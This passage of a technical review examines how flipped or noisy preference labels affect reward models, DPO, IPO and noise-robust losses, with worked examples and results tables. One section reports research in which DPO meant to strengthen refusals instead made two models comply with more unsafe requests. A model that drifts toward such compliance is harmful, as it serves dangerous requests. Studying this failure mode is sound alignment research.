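Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 experiments with simulated annotators, whose error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. They compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers that take one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifiers were more robust at higher error rates. To evaluate each model, they generated 500 responses to a prompt and kept the one the model scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-N, uses only the order of the scores, so the experiments couldn't have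 detected harm from distorted gaps between them.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does use the gaps, because it multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, a gap of 4.60 multiplies the odds by 99, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces the gap to 1.35 and the factor to 3.9. Lowering β would compensate if every gap shrank by the same proportion, but larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. Setting β to 0.6 roughly restores the effect of the smallest gaps, while the largest still has less than half its original effect on the log-odds.

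Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the reward ranks every pair correctly, the best model under the penalty is better on average than the reference model. It may still be worse than the model the true reward would have produced. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real model often can't do this, because it can't distinguish its correct responses from its incorrect ones.

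Suppose a model can either answer a question about a drug dose from memory or say that it isn't sure. Its memory is right 75% of the time and dangerously wrong otherwise. Suppose also that 75% of judges prefer a correct dose to the unsure response, and 99% prefer the unsure response to a dangerous dose. If the unsure response scores zero, the correct dose scores 1.10 and the dangerous one −4.60. Answering from memory then averages 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 4.60 = −0.33, so training favours saying "I'm not sure". If 20% of the labels are flipped, the scores become 0.62 and −1.35, and answering from memory averages +0.13. Training now favours answering from memory, even though the reward model still ranks the three responses correctly.

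*ResponseRank* points out that decisions with uncertain outcomes require the strength of preferences as well as their order. But even clean labels may not supply the right strength, because a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently judges choose one response, not how much better it is. If 99% of judges prefer a response without a typo to one with it, and 99% prefer a response recommending a safe dose to one recommending a dangerous dose, the two reward gaps are the same size.

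The size of the gaps between scores also affects training speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to most of the responses that a language model currently produces, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly. A more accurate reward model can therefore improve the language model more slowly than a less accurate one that spreads its scores more widely.

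The reward model's own scores also don't show whether optimisation is working. Wu used reward models trained on different shares of swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet that reward model's scores, like those of all the others, rose as the number of candidates grew.

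*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) suggests that random disagreement mainly makes learning slower. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300,000 separate pairs, and trained smaller reward models on up to the full set. In one version of the labels, the higher-scoring response always won. In the other, they drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

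Researchers measured the largest gain in true reward that each trained model could deliver. Their theory predicts that this gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as long as the KL budget (how far the language model may move from the reference model) is large enough. Growth slows because choosing a response resembles picking the highest of many random draws, and the expected maximum rises more slowly as the number of draws grows. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in best-of-N gains with noiseless labels and 95% with noisy ones.

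These figures show that noise preserves the shape of the curve, but not how much it lowers the reward at a given number of comparisons. The noise was also the kind that the Bradley-Terry model allows for, so enough comparisons can overcome it, and it even helps to reveal the size of the gaps in reward.

Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of responses that, unlike best-of-N, depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. But they tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the result that scored best on the true reward. Choosing the strength this way would cancel any uniform error in scale, and a developer without access to the true reward can't do it.

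## What DPO does with wrong labels and near-identical responses

DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, so randomly flipped labels shrink its margins in the same way. But DPO computes the margin from the language model's own probabilities, which causes two more problems. A pair with only one label has no finite target margin, and training on two similar responses can lower the probability of both.

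### The ideal margin

Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability p, and the data contain many labels for this pair. As in the earlier example of 100 judges, the average loss is lowest where σ(m) = p. Solving for m gives the ideal margin,

m = log( p / (1 − p) ).

For a tie, p is 0.5 and the ideal margin is zero, so the trained model should keep the reference model's odds between the two responses. The constant β doesn't appear in the formula. It determines how far the probabilities must move to produce the margin, because the odds of A against B change by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). (Chen and colleagues give this factor correctly but print the margin with an extra β.)

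| Preference probability p | Ideal margin | Change in odds, β = 0.5 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.25-fold | 58-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 9-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 81-fold | 3.5-billion-fold |
| 1 (a single label, fitted exactly) | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Most preference pairs have only one label, so they belong in the last row, where the target margin is infinite for near-ties and obvious winners alike. Training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, and similar near-ties with opposite labels partly cancel each other out. That may be why Chen and colleagues found that adding near-ties kept DPO closer to the reference model, though its translations and summaries got worse.

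### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base a well-known criticism of DPO on the infinite target in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They show that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, both RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. If one response always wins, the reward gap is infinite, and the model that maximises this objective never produces the loser, however large β is.

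Few real preferences are unanimous, but they often look unanimous in a small sample of labels. If 80% of judges prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a pair with only one label will always look unanimous. If DPO fitted these labels exactly, it would ignore the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO loses this protection because it removes the reward model.

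Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always has some effect. In the notation used here, and apart from a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

(m − 1/2)².

IPO's target is a margin of 0.5, which corresponds to a change of 1/(2β) in the log-odds. The margin in the earlier blue-sky example was already 0.5, so IPO would leave it unchanged, whereas DPO would continue to widen it, with a weight of 0.38.

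If a pair has many labels, its ideal IPO margin is p − 1/2, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies every such margin by 1 − 2ε, whether it is large or small. Multiplying β by the same factor would therefore undo the shrinkage. This doesn't work for DPO, because its ideal margin is the log-odds of p, which flips don't shrink by a constant factor.

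Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no text. With three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO gave the top response a probability of nearly 100% at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. DPO also drove a response's probability to zero if it never won a comparison. This second result is more worrying for real data, where most rejected responses appear only once.

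Their four-response example is less convincing. They report that DPO favoured a response that wins about half its comparisons over one that wins 75% of them. But if every pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by win rate, so DPO's optimum should favour the response that wins 75%. Uneven sampling or incomplete training might explain the result.

IPO limits how far one label can move the model, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. A near-tie with one label has the same target as a clear win, and a flipped label has a target of 1/2 in the wrong direction. IPO's gradient also grows without limit as the margin moves away from the target, so a label that the model strongly contradicts can have more influence than it would in DPO.

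### Why wrong labels pull hard

DPO weights each label's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the margin in the label's direction. Suppose a model has learned to prefer correct sums to incorrect ones by a margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair of sums then has a weight of 0.05. If the label is flipped, the margin becomes −3 and the weight rises to 0.95, about 20 times as large. One wrong label for every 20 correct ones is therefore enough to stop the margin from growing. The formula for the ideal margin also gives 3 at this ratio, since log 20 is 3.0.

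DPO would weight the pair just as heavily if the label were right and the model were wrong, which is how it corrects a model's mistakes.

At the start of training every margin is zero, so right and wrong labels have equal weights. Wrong labels gain influence as the model learns the general pattern, which suggests that longer training does more harm when the data are noisy. Liang and colleagues found this when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second passes. The model may also memorise wrong labels in later passes, which lowers their weights but doesn't undo the damage.

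### How much performance falls

Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how noise affects DPO. For each of their two tasks, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, they fine-tuned T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, and sampled eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, and used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

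They tested random flips, the temperature-based judge described earlier, and a judge that adds a normally distributed error to each response's score before comparing the scores. They adjusted each type of noise to produce flip rates from 5% to 50% and repeated every experiment 5–10 times.

As the flip rate rose, the win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply. Below a flip rate of 30%, each increase of 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At a flip rate of 45%, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where labels contain no information, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

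Later papers, including a later version of Liang and colleagues' paper, quote a 30-point loss for every 10-point increase in noise without mentioning that this applies only when noise is above 40%. The abstract by Gao and colleagues makes this misreading easy because it gives the 30-point figure as an example and omits the condition. A developer who reduces the flip rate from 25% to 15% should expect to gain less than 10 points.

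A calculation explains most of the curve's shape. Flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the better response's average lead, in share of labels, by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect that lead grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with clean data, this is about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%. A dataset with spare labels can make up for a 20% flip rate but not a 45% one.

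The type of noise made no significant difference at a given flip rate. This is a little surprising, because temperature and score errors mostly flip near-ties, where a wrong label should matter less. None of the three types systematically favours a feature such as length, so the result doesn't show that errors caused by skimming or flattery are as harmless as random ones. Stronger regularisation didn't help either. Raising β sometimes reduced the win rate further, as did raising the dropout rate (the share of a network's internal signals that training randomly switches off).

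The experiments by Liang and colleagues look more alarming. They report that DPO's performance drops sharply when only 10% of labels are flipped. In a later version, they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with a fixed set of responses:

| Model and training data | DPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | IPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
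| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 88.5, 87.3, 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca instructions | 69.8, 68.3, 65.8 | 68.7, 64.6, 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0, 56.8, 49.6 | 62.0, 57.0, 45.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5, 56.2, 54.0 | 59.8, 55.4, 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca instructions | 51.1, 46.1, 44.7 | 51.8, 50.6, 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 | 54.2, 50.8, 51.6 |

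As the share of flipped labels rises from 0 to 20%, DPO's largest loss is 14.4 points, or about 7 points for every 10 percentage points of flipped labels. The other five losses are between 1.5 and 6.2 points. Taken at face value, these losses are no steeper than the gentle part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found.

Gao and colleagues start with labels that are correct by definition, while Liang and colleagues flip labels that already contain errors. If 25% of those labels are wrong, flipping 10% at random raises the error rate only to 30%, because some flips correct existing errors. Flipping 20% raises it to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. The 14.4-point loss would then come from an increase of only 10 points in the true error rate, near where the curve becomes steep. A large drop at 10% is easier to explain if the data were already noisy, but nobody knows the initial error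 rate.

The table also compares IPO with DPO on real text. When the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, IPO lost less than DPO in three of the six comparisons and more in the other three. IPO's finite target helped greatly with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries (IPO lost 2.6 points and DPO lost 21.6), but not with Mistral-7B on the same data (16.8 and 13.4). DPO's infinite target is a flaw at the optimum, but training stopped well short of the optimum for these models.

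### Why some data tolerate more flips

The harm from flipped labels also depends on how easily the model can distinguish situations that call for different responses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove this for DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − m). They study the first part of training, whereas most theory describes training that has reached its optimum. Their setting is closer to practice because developers usually stop early.

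In their setting, each response is a single token, and the correct response to every prompt is either one token or its opposite, such as "Yes" or "No". A language model converts a prompt into a vector of d numbers before it chooses the next token. Im and Li assume that the vectors cluster around one direction for prompts where "Yes" is right and around another where "No" is right. A number γ measures how tight the clusters are. If the directions are far enough apart and the flip rate is below

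1/2 − (a constant) × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of labelled prompts, then with high probability the share of new pairs with a margin in the wrong direction is at most

(a constant) × exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ).

The second formula doesn't include the flip rate, so the guarantee is as good as for clean data as long as the flip rate stays below the limit. With d = 512 and γ = 1, the exponential is e^(−34), which is practically zero. With γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, so the guarantee is worthless. Looser clusters also lower the permitted flip rate, and the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly to one half.

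Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B to accept or reject statements that express a particular attitude. The average vectors for the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart for willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties who can't communicate) and 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. As they raised the flip rate from 0% to 50%, accuracy began its steady decline later for the well-separated attitude than for the other. IPO and SLiC showed the same pattern. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated fewer.

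The result helps explain why the same flip rate does different amounts of damage in different datasets, and even in the same dataset with different models. It applies less directly to open-ended writing, where responses run to hundreds of tokens and many different responses are acceptable. Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies between examples, but this requires the errors to be unrelated to the vectors. If most wrong labels fall on long, friendly answers, which probably have similar vectors, a low average rate does not protect those answers.

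### Similar text and similar quality

Two responses can have nearly identical text but differ greatly in quality. "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112" differ by one digit, but only the first is correct. A precise medical explanation of vaccines and a plain-English one may have almost no sentences in common, yet split judges evenly. The ideal margin depends on the preference probability, and therefore on perceived quality. How the model represents the text largely determines whether training reaches that margin by making the chosen response more likely.

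The reason is that DPO constrains only the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. In the blue-sky example, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 1.5 and the rejected response's fell by 3.5, which gave a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen by 2 and the rejected response's by 7, the margin and the loss would be the same. But the model would be only about a seventh as likely to produce the chosen response as it was before training, and the lost probability would have gone to responses that nobody compared.

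This is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### How displacement works

The simplest case has a single prompt and one-token responses. A language model has a fixed vector for every token, and a token is more probable when its vector aligns with the model's internal vector for the prompt. When DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", it moves the internal vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Every other token gains or loses probability according to how well its vector aligns with that difference.

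Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. (Real ones have thousands, with less tidy meanings.)

| Token | Vector | Alignment with "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 10% | 86% |

The last column shows the result of moving the internal vector by (1, −1) while the token vectors stay fixed. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to 126, which lowers the DPO loss. But "Never" is a more negative word than "No", so moving away from it also moves the model towards "Yes".

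Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
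|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

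The preferred token lost probability in every case. When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. But tokens with a different meaning gained when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

Longer responses add the internal vectors that the model computes at each token. Razin and colleagues analyse these by treating each vector as something training can adjust freely, a simplification that makes the mathematics manageable. Their analysis leads to a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let a be the sum of the internal vectors along the chosen response and b the sum along the rejected one. Then

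CHES = a · b − a · a,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

Length has a strong effect on the score because a model's internal vectors tend to point in broadly similar directions. If they were all the same unit vector, a chosen response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100, and swapping the label would give 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. The scores for the two labels always add up to minus the squared distance between a and b, so they can't both be positive. A flipped label can therefore cause displacement or prevent it.

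To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. Sets with higher scores always reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, and the sets with the lowest scores increased it. Neither the similarity of the two responses' final internal vectors nor the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted displacement, so shared wording isn't a reliable sign that a pair will cause it. IPO gave similar results, as the theory predicts for any loss that depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

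### When training to refuse produces compliance

Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They had each model write two responses to every request in a safety benchmark, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model's scores determined which was labelled as preferred.

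After DPO, the share of training requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests that the models hadn't seen. Choosing the winner at random when both responses were of the same type gave similar results, so wrong labels weren't the cause. Training made both refusals in a pair less likely and compliant responses more likely.

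Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response's probability also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement either.

Margin-based tests don't detect this kind of failure. Im and Li count a pair as correct whenever its margin is positive, so a model that has become less likely to give either response can still score 100%. Their results show how well DPO learns to rank responses when labels are noisy, but not how often the model produces the better one.

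### Which near-ties are at risk

Displacement is mainly a risk for near-ties whose responses the model represents similarly, such as two refusals of the same request. It can also affect pairs with a clear winner if the responses are similar enough or the rejected one is much longer.

| Pair | How the model is likely to represent the texts | Quality | Risk of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two polite refusals of an unsafe request | Alike | Near-tie | High |
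| "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112" | Alike | Clear winner | Possible |
| Technical and plain explanations of vaccines, of similar length | Differently | Near-tie or incomparable | Lower |
| A refusal and a harmful answer | Differently | Clear winner | Lower |

The two vaccine explanations have only one label, so DPO favors one of them arbitrarily and has no finite margin at which to stop, even if training never lowers the probability of the chosen explanation. More labels for that pair would bring the ideal margin close to zero. More labels may not keep the two refusals from becoming less likely, because DPO can reach even a small margin by lowering both probabilities.

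The harm from displacement depends on where the probability goes, which Razin and colleagues say is hard to predict outside simple settings. If training makes two similar refusals less likely, the main alternative is to comply, but if it makes two similar summaries less likely, the model may write a third that is just as good. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, so displacement may often be harmless there.

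## Corrections that assume one error rate for all pairs

Several remedies change only the loss. They assume that each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε, below one half, regardless of the prompt or responses. A pair with an obvious winner is then as likely to be mislabeled as a near-tie. This assumption lets developers correct for noise without extra labels or a second model.

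The DPO loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), where m is the margin in the direction of the recorded label. If that label is wrong, the loss should have been ℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + m. The remedies differ in how they treat this second term.

### Smoothing the label

Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the losses for the two directions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. The formula is

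cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

With ε = 0.2, this loss treats every label as 80% likely to be right. It is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.39 here. The gradient weight, σ(−m) − ε, is zero at that margin and negative above it, so training reduces any larger margin. A pair with a single label therefore has a finite target margin, as it does in IPO.

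However, smoothing has the same effect, on average, as flipping each label a second time with probability ε, so it doesn't undo the original flips. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and errors flip 20% of a large number of labels. DPO settles at a preference probability of 80%, a margin of 1.39. cDPO settles at 68%, a margin of 0.75, which is further from the true 100%. Smoothing helps when the model would otherwise memorise wrong labels, because it limits the margin the model learns from any one label.

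Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], the exact negative log-likelihood of the observed label when flips are possible. They object that both losses are biased estimates of the loss on clean labels. That is correct, but with many labels the exact loss is still lowest when σ(m) equals the true preference probability, because the predicted share of labels, flips included, then matches the observed share. The exact loss deserves a test, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't include one.

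### Subtracting the flips

Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the loss for the opposite direction and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The average of this loss over possible flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Let m be the margin in the correct direction. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε the label is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). In the average, the coefficients of ℓ(−m) are −ε(1 − ε) and ε(1 − ε), so they cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(m) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by the denominator, which is also 1 − 2ε, leaves ℓ(m).

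Some later papers print this formula differently, so the original is the safer source. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the smoothed loss under the name rDPO. An appendix by Nishimori and colleagues has a plus sign where the minus should be, which turns rDPO into cDPO divided by 1 − 2ε.

The sign matters a great deal. Using the identity for ℓ(−m), the rDPO loss simplifies to

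ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss and rDPO subtracts one. As the margin grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while the second term keeps falling, so on a pair with one label the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2 the gradient weight is σ(−m) + 1/3, and it never drops below a third however large the margin becomes. DPO's target for a single label is also infinite, but its push at least fades.

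More labels per pair can give rDPO a finite target. If a share q of the labels favours A, the average loss is lowest where

σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If the true preference probability is 90% and the flip rate is 20%, the expected share is 74%, and the formula returns 90%. But if nine of ten labels happen to favour A, it returns 117%, which no margin can produce, and the loss again falls without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their method applies to other losses. Applied to IPO, it gives a target margin of 1 / (2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.83 at ε = 0.2, so that version would remain bounded even with one label.

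The rDPO correction removes bias but increases variance. For a pair with margin m, random flips at rate ε give the loss a standard deviation of |m| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε). At a margin of 2, where the clean loss is only 0.13, the standard deviation is 1.3 for a flip rate of 20% and 4.9 for a flip rate of 40%. It therefore takes a lot of data for the average corrected loss to get close to the clean loss.

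The guarantee that Chowdhury and colleagues prove has the same dependence. They assume that the model's log-probabilities depend linearly on d fixed features, up to normalisation, and that the starting model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. With n pairs and a fixed β, the average reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n).

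Matching the guarantee for DPO on clean labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, the same factor as in the earlier calculation for DPO. The theorem also assumes that ε is known and restricts the parameters to a bounded region, which keeps the loss from going to minus infinity. For neural networks, the error bound contains a term that more data doesn't remove.

### Losses that need no error rate

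Some losses make the flips cancel without an estimate of ε. A loss L is symmetric if L(m) + L(−m) is the same constant K at every margin. Under random flips, its expected value on a pair is

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = (1 − ε)L(m) + ε(K − L(m)) = (1 − 2ε)L(m) + εK.

For each pair, flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant. If ε is the same for every pair, they do the same to the total, so the model with the lowest expected loss on clean labels also has the lowest on noisy ones. Nishimori and colleagues use this result in SymPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one. They test two symmetric losses on language models, the sigmoid loss σ(−m) and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat outside that range.

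However, with a symmetric loss, the learned margins no longer measure the strength of a preference. If 51% of judges prefer A, the expected sigmoid loss falls as the margin grows, with no finite minimum, just as it does if 99% prefer A. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of rewards but not their size. Sometimes they don't recover the order either. In the earlier example with four responses, where flips wrongly put B ahead of A, the sigmoid loss would be immune to the flips, but it would drive all three measured gaps towards infinity and leave the order of A and B undetermined.

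The gradient also vanishes when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the label. Under the sigmoid loss, a pair's weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is at most 0.25 and close to zero in both cases. Many wrong labels therefore have little effect on training when the model strongly disagrees with them, but so do right labels that would have corrected its worst mistakes.

ROPO compromises by mixing the two kinds of loss. In the later version of the paper that introduced it, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, use

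[4α / (1 + α)²] · ( ℓ(m) + α σ(−m) ),

where α is at least 1 and the factor in front makes the largest gradient weight equal to 1. At their setting of α = 14, this is about 0.25 times the DPO loss plus 3.5 times the sigmoid loss. They keep some of the DPO loss because its softer optimum may prevent the model from disregarding minority preferences.

### One pair under each loss

The model in the earlier example prefers correct sums to incorrect ones by a margin of 3, so a flipped pair has a margin of −3. The table gives the gradient weights for ε = 0.2 and α = 14 at these and other margins, including the earlier blue-sky pair's margin of 0.5.

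| Margin in the label's direction | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid | ROPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

rDPO is designed to resist wrong labels, but it gives this flipped label more weight than any of the other methods does. It compensates by letting correct labels keep raising the margin. At this margin, one flipped label cancels about 20 correct ones in DPO, 3.4 in rDPO, 2.3 under ROPO's loss and exactly one under the sigmoid loss. Under cDPO, even correct labels lower the margin, because it has already passed cDPO's target.

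If exactly 20% of the labels are flipped, rDPO's average push is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.29, or 0.05, the same as DPO's push on clean labels, though the average in any single batch may be far from this.

### Experiments with injected flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, wrote four continuations for the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99, so the flipped labels caused no measurable loss for rDPO, but this test can't detect small losses because both methods scored close to the maximum.

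A second version of the experiment used separate reward models and reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss. Smoothing helped here, although it had made DPO's results worse.

They added no label flips to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. They tried four values of ε for rDPO and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. The table shows how many points each method added to the starting model's win rate against the chosen responses.

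| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The comparison somewhat favours rDPO, because cDPO had to use the ε that suited rDPO. The ranking also follows the size of the gradient weights, so some of rDPO's lead may come from moving the model further in the same number of steps rather than from correcting labels.

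Liang and colleagues compared the methods on larger models, choosing ε separately for each dataset and noise level. These are the leads over DPO, in percentage points of win rate, at each share of injected flips:

| Model and training data | rDPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | Full ROPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | −3.6, −1.7, +0.6 | +0.5, +2.4, +5.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca instructions | −1.4, −0.5, +0.5 | +5.6, +8.0, +8.2 |
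| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | −0.6, −2.4, +3.0 | +16.0, +21.0, +26.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −2.7, +0.9, +1.9 | +8.4, +13.3, +12.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca instructions | −1.3, +4.1, +5.2 | +4.8, +8.3, +9.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | −2.0, +6.6, +10.8 | +22.0, +35.6, +44.0 |

Liang and colleagues find that rDPO does worse than DPO in all six cases without injected flips and better in all six when 40% of labels are flipped. We would expect this from a correction that adds variance and helps only when there is enough bias to remove. These results support a more favorable reading than the paper's conclusion that rDPO can't reliably offset noise.

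ROPO's much larger leads don't come only from its loss. After each round of training, the full method drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the model writes three new responses to the same prompt. The method pairs each one with each of the two original responses, making six candidate pairs, and always labels the original as better. It then adds the candidate with the lowest loss to the dataset. This gives ROPO training data that the other methods don't use, and it assumes that the model's own responses are worse than the ones already in the dataset.

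An ablation on Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback separates the parts:

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
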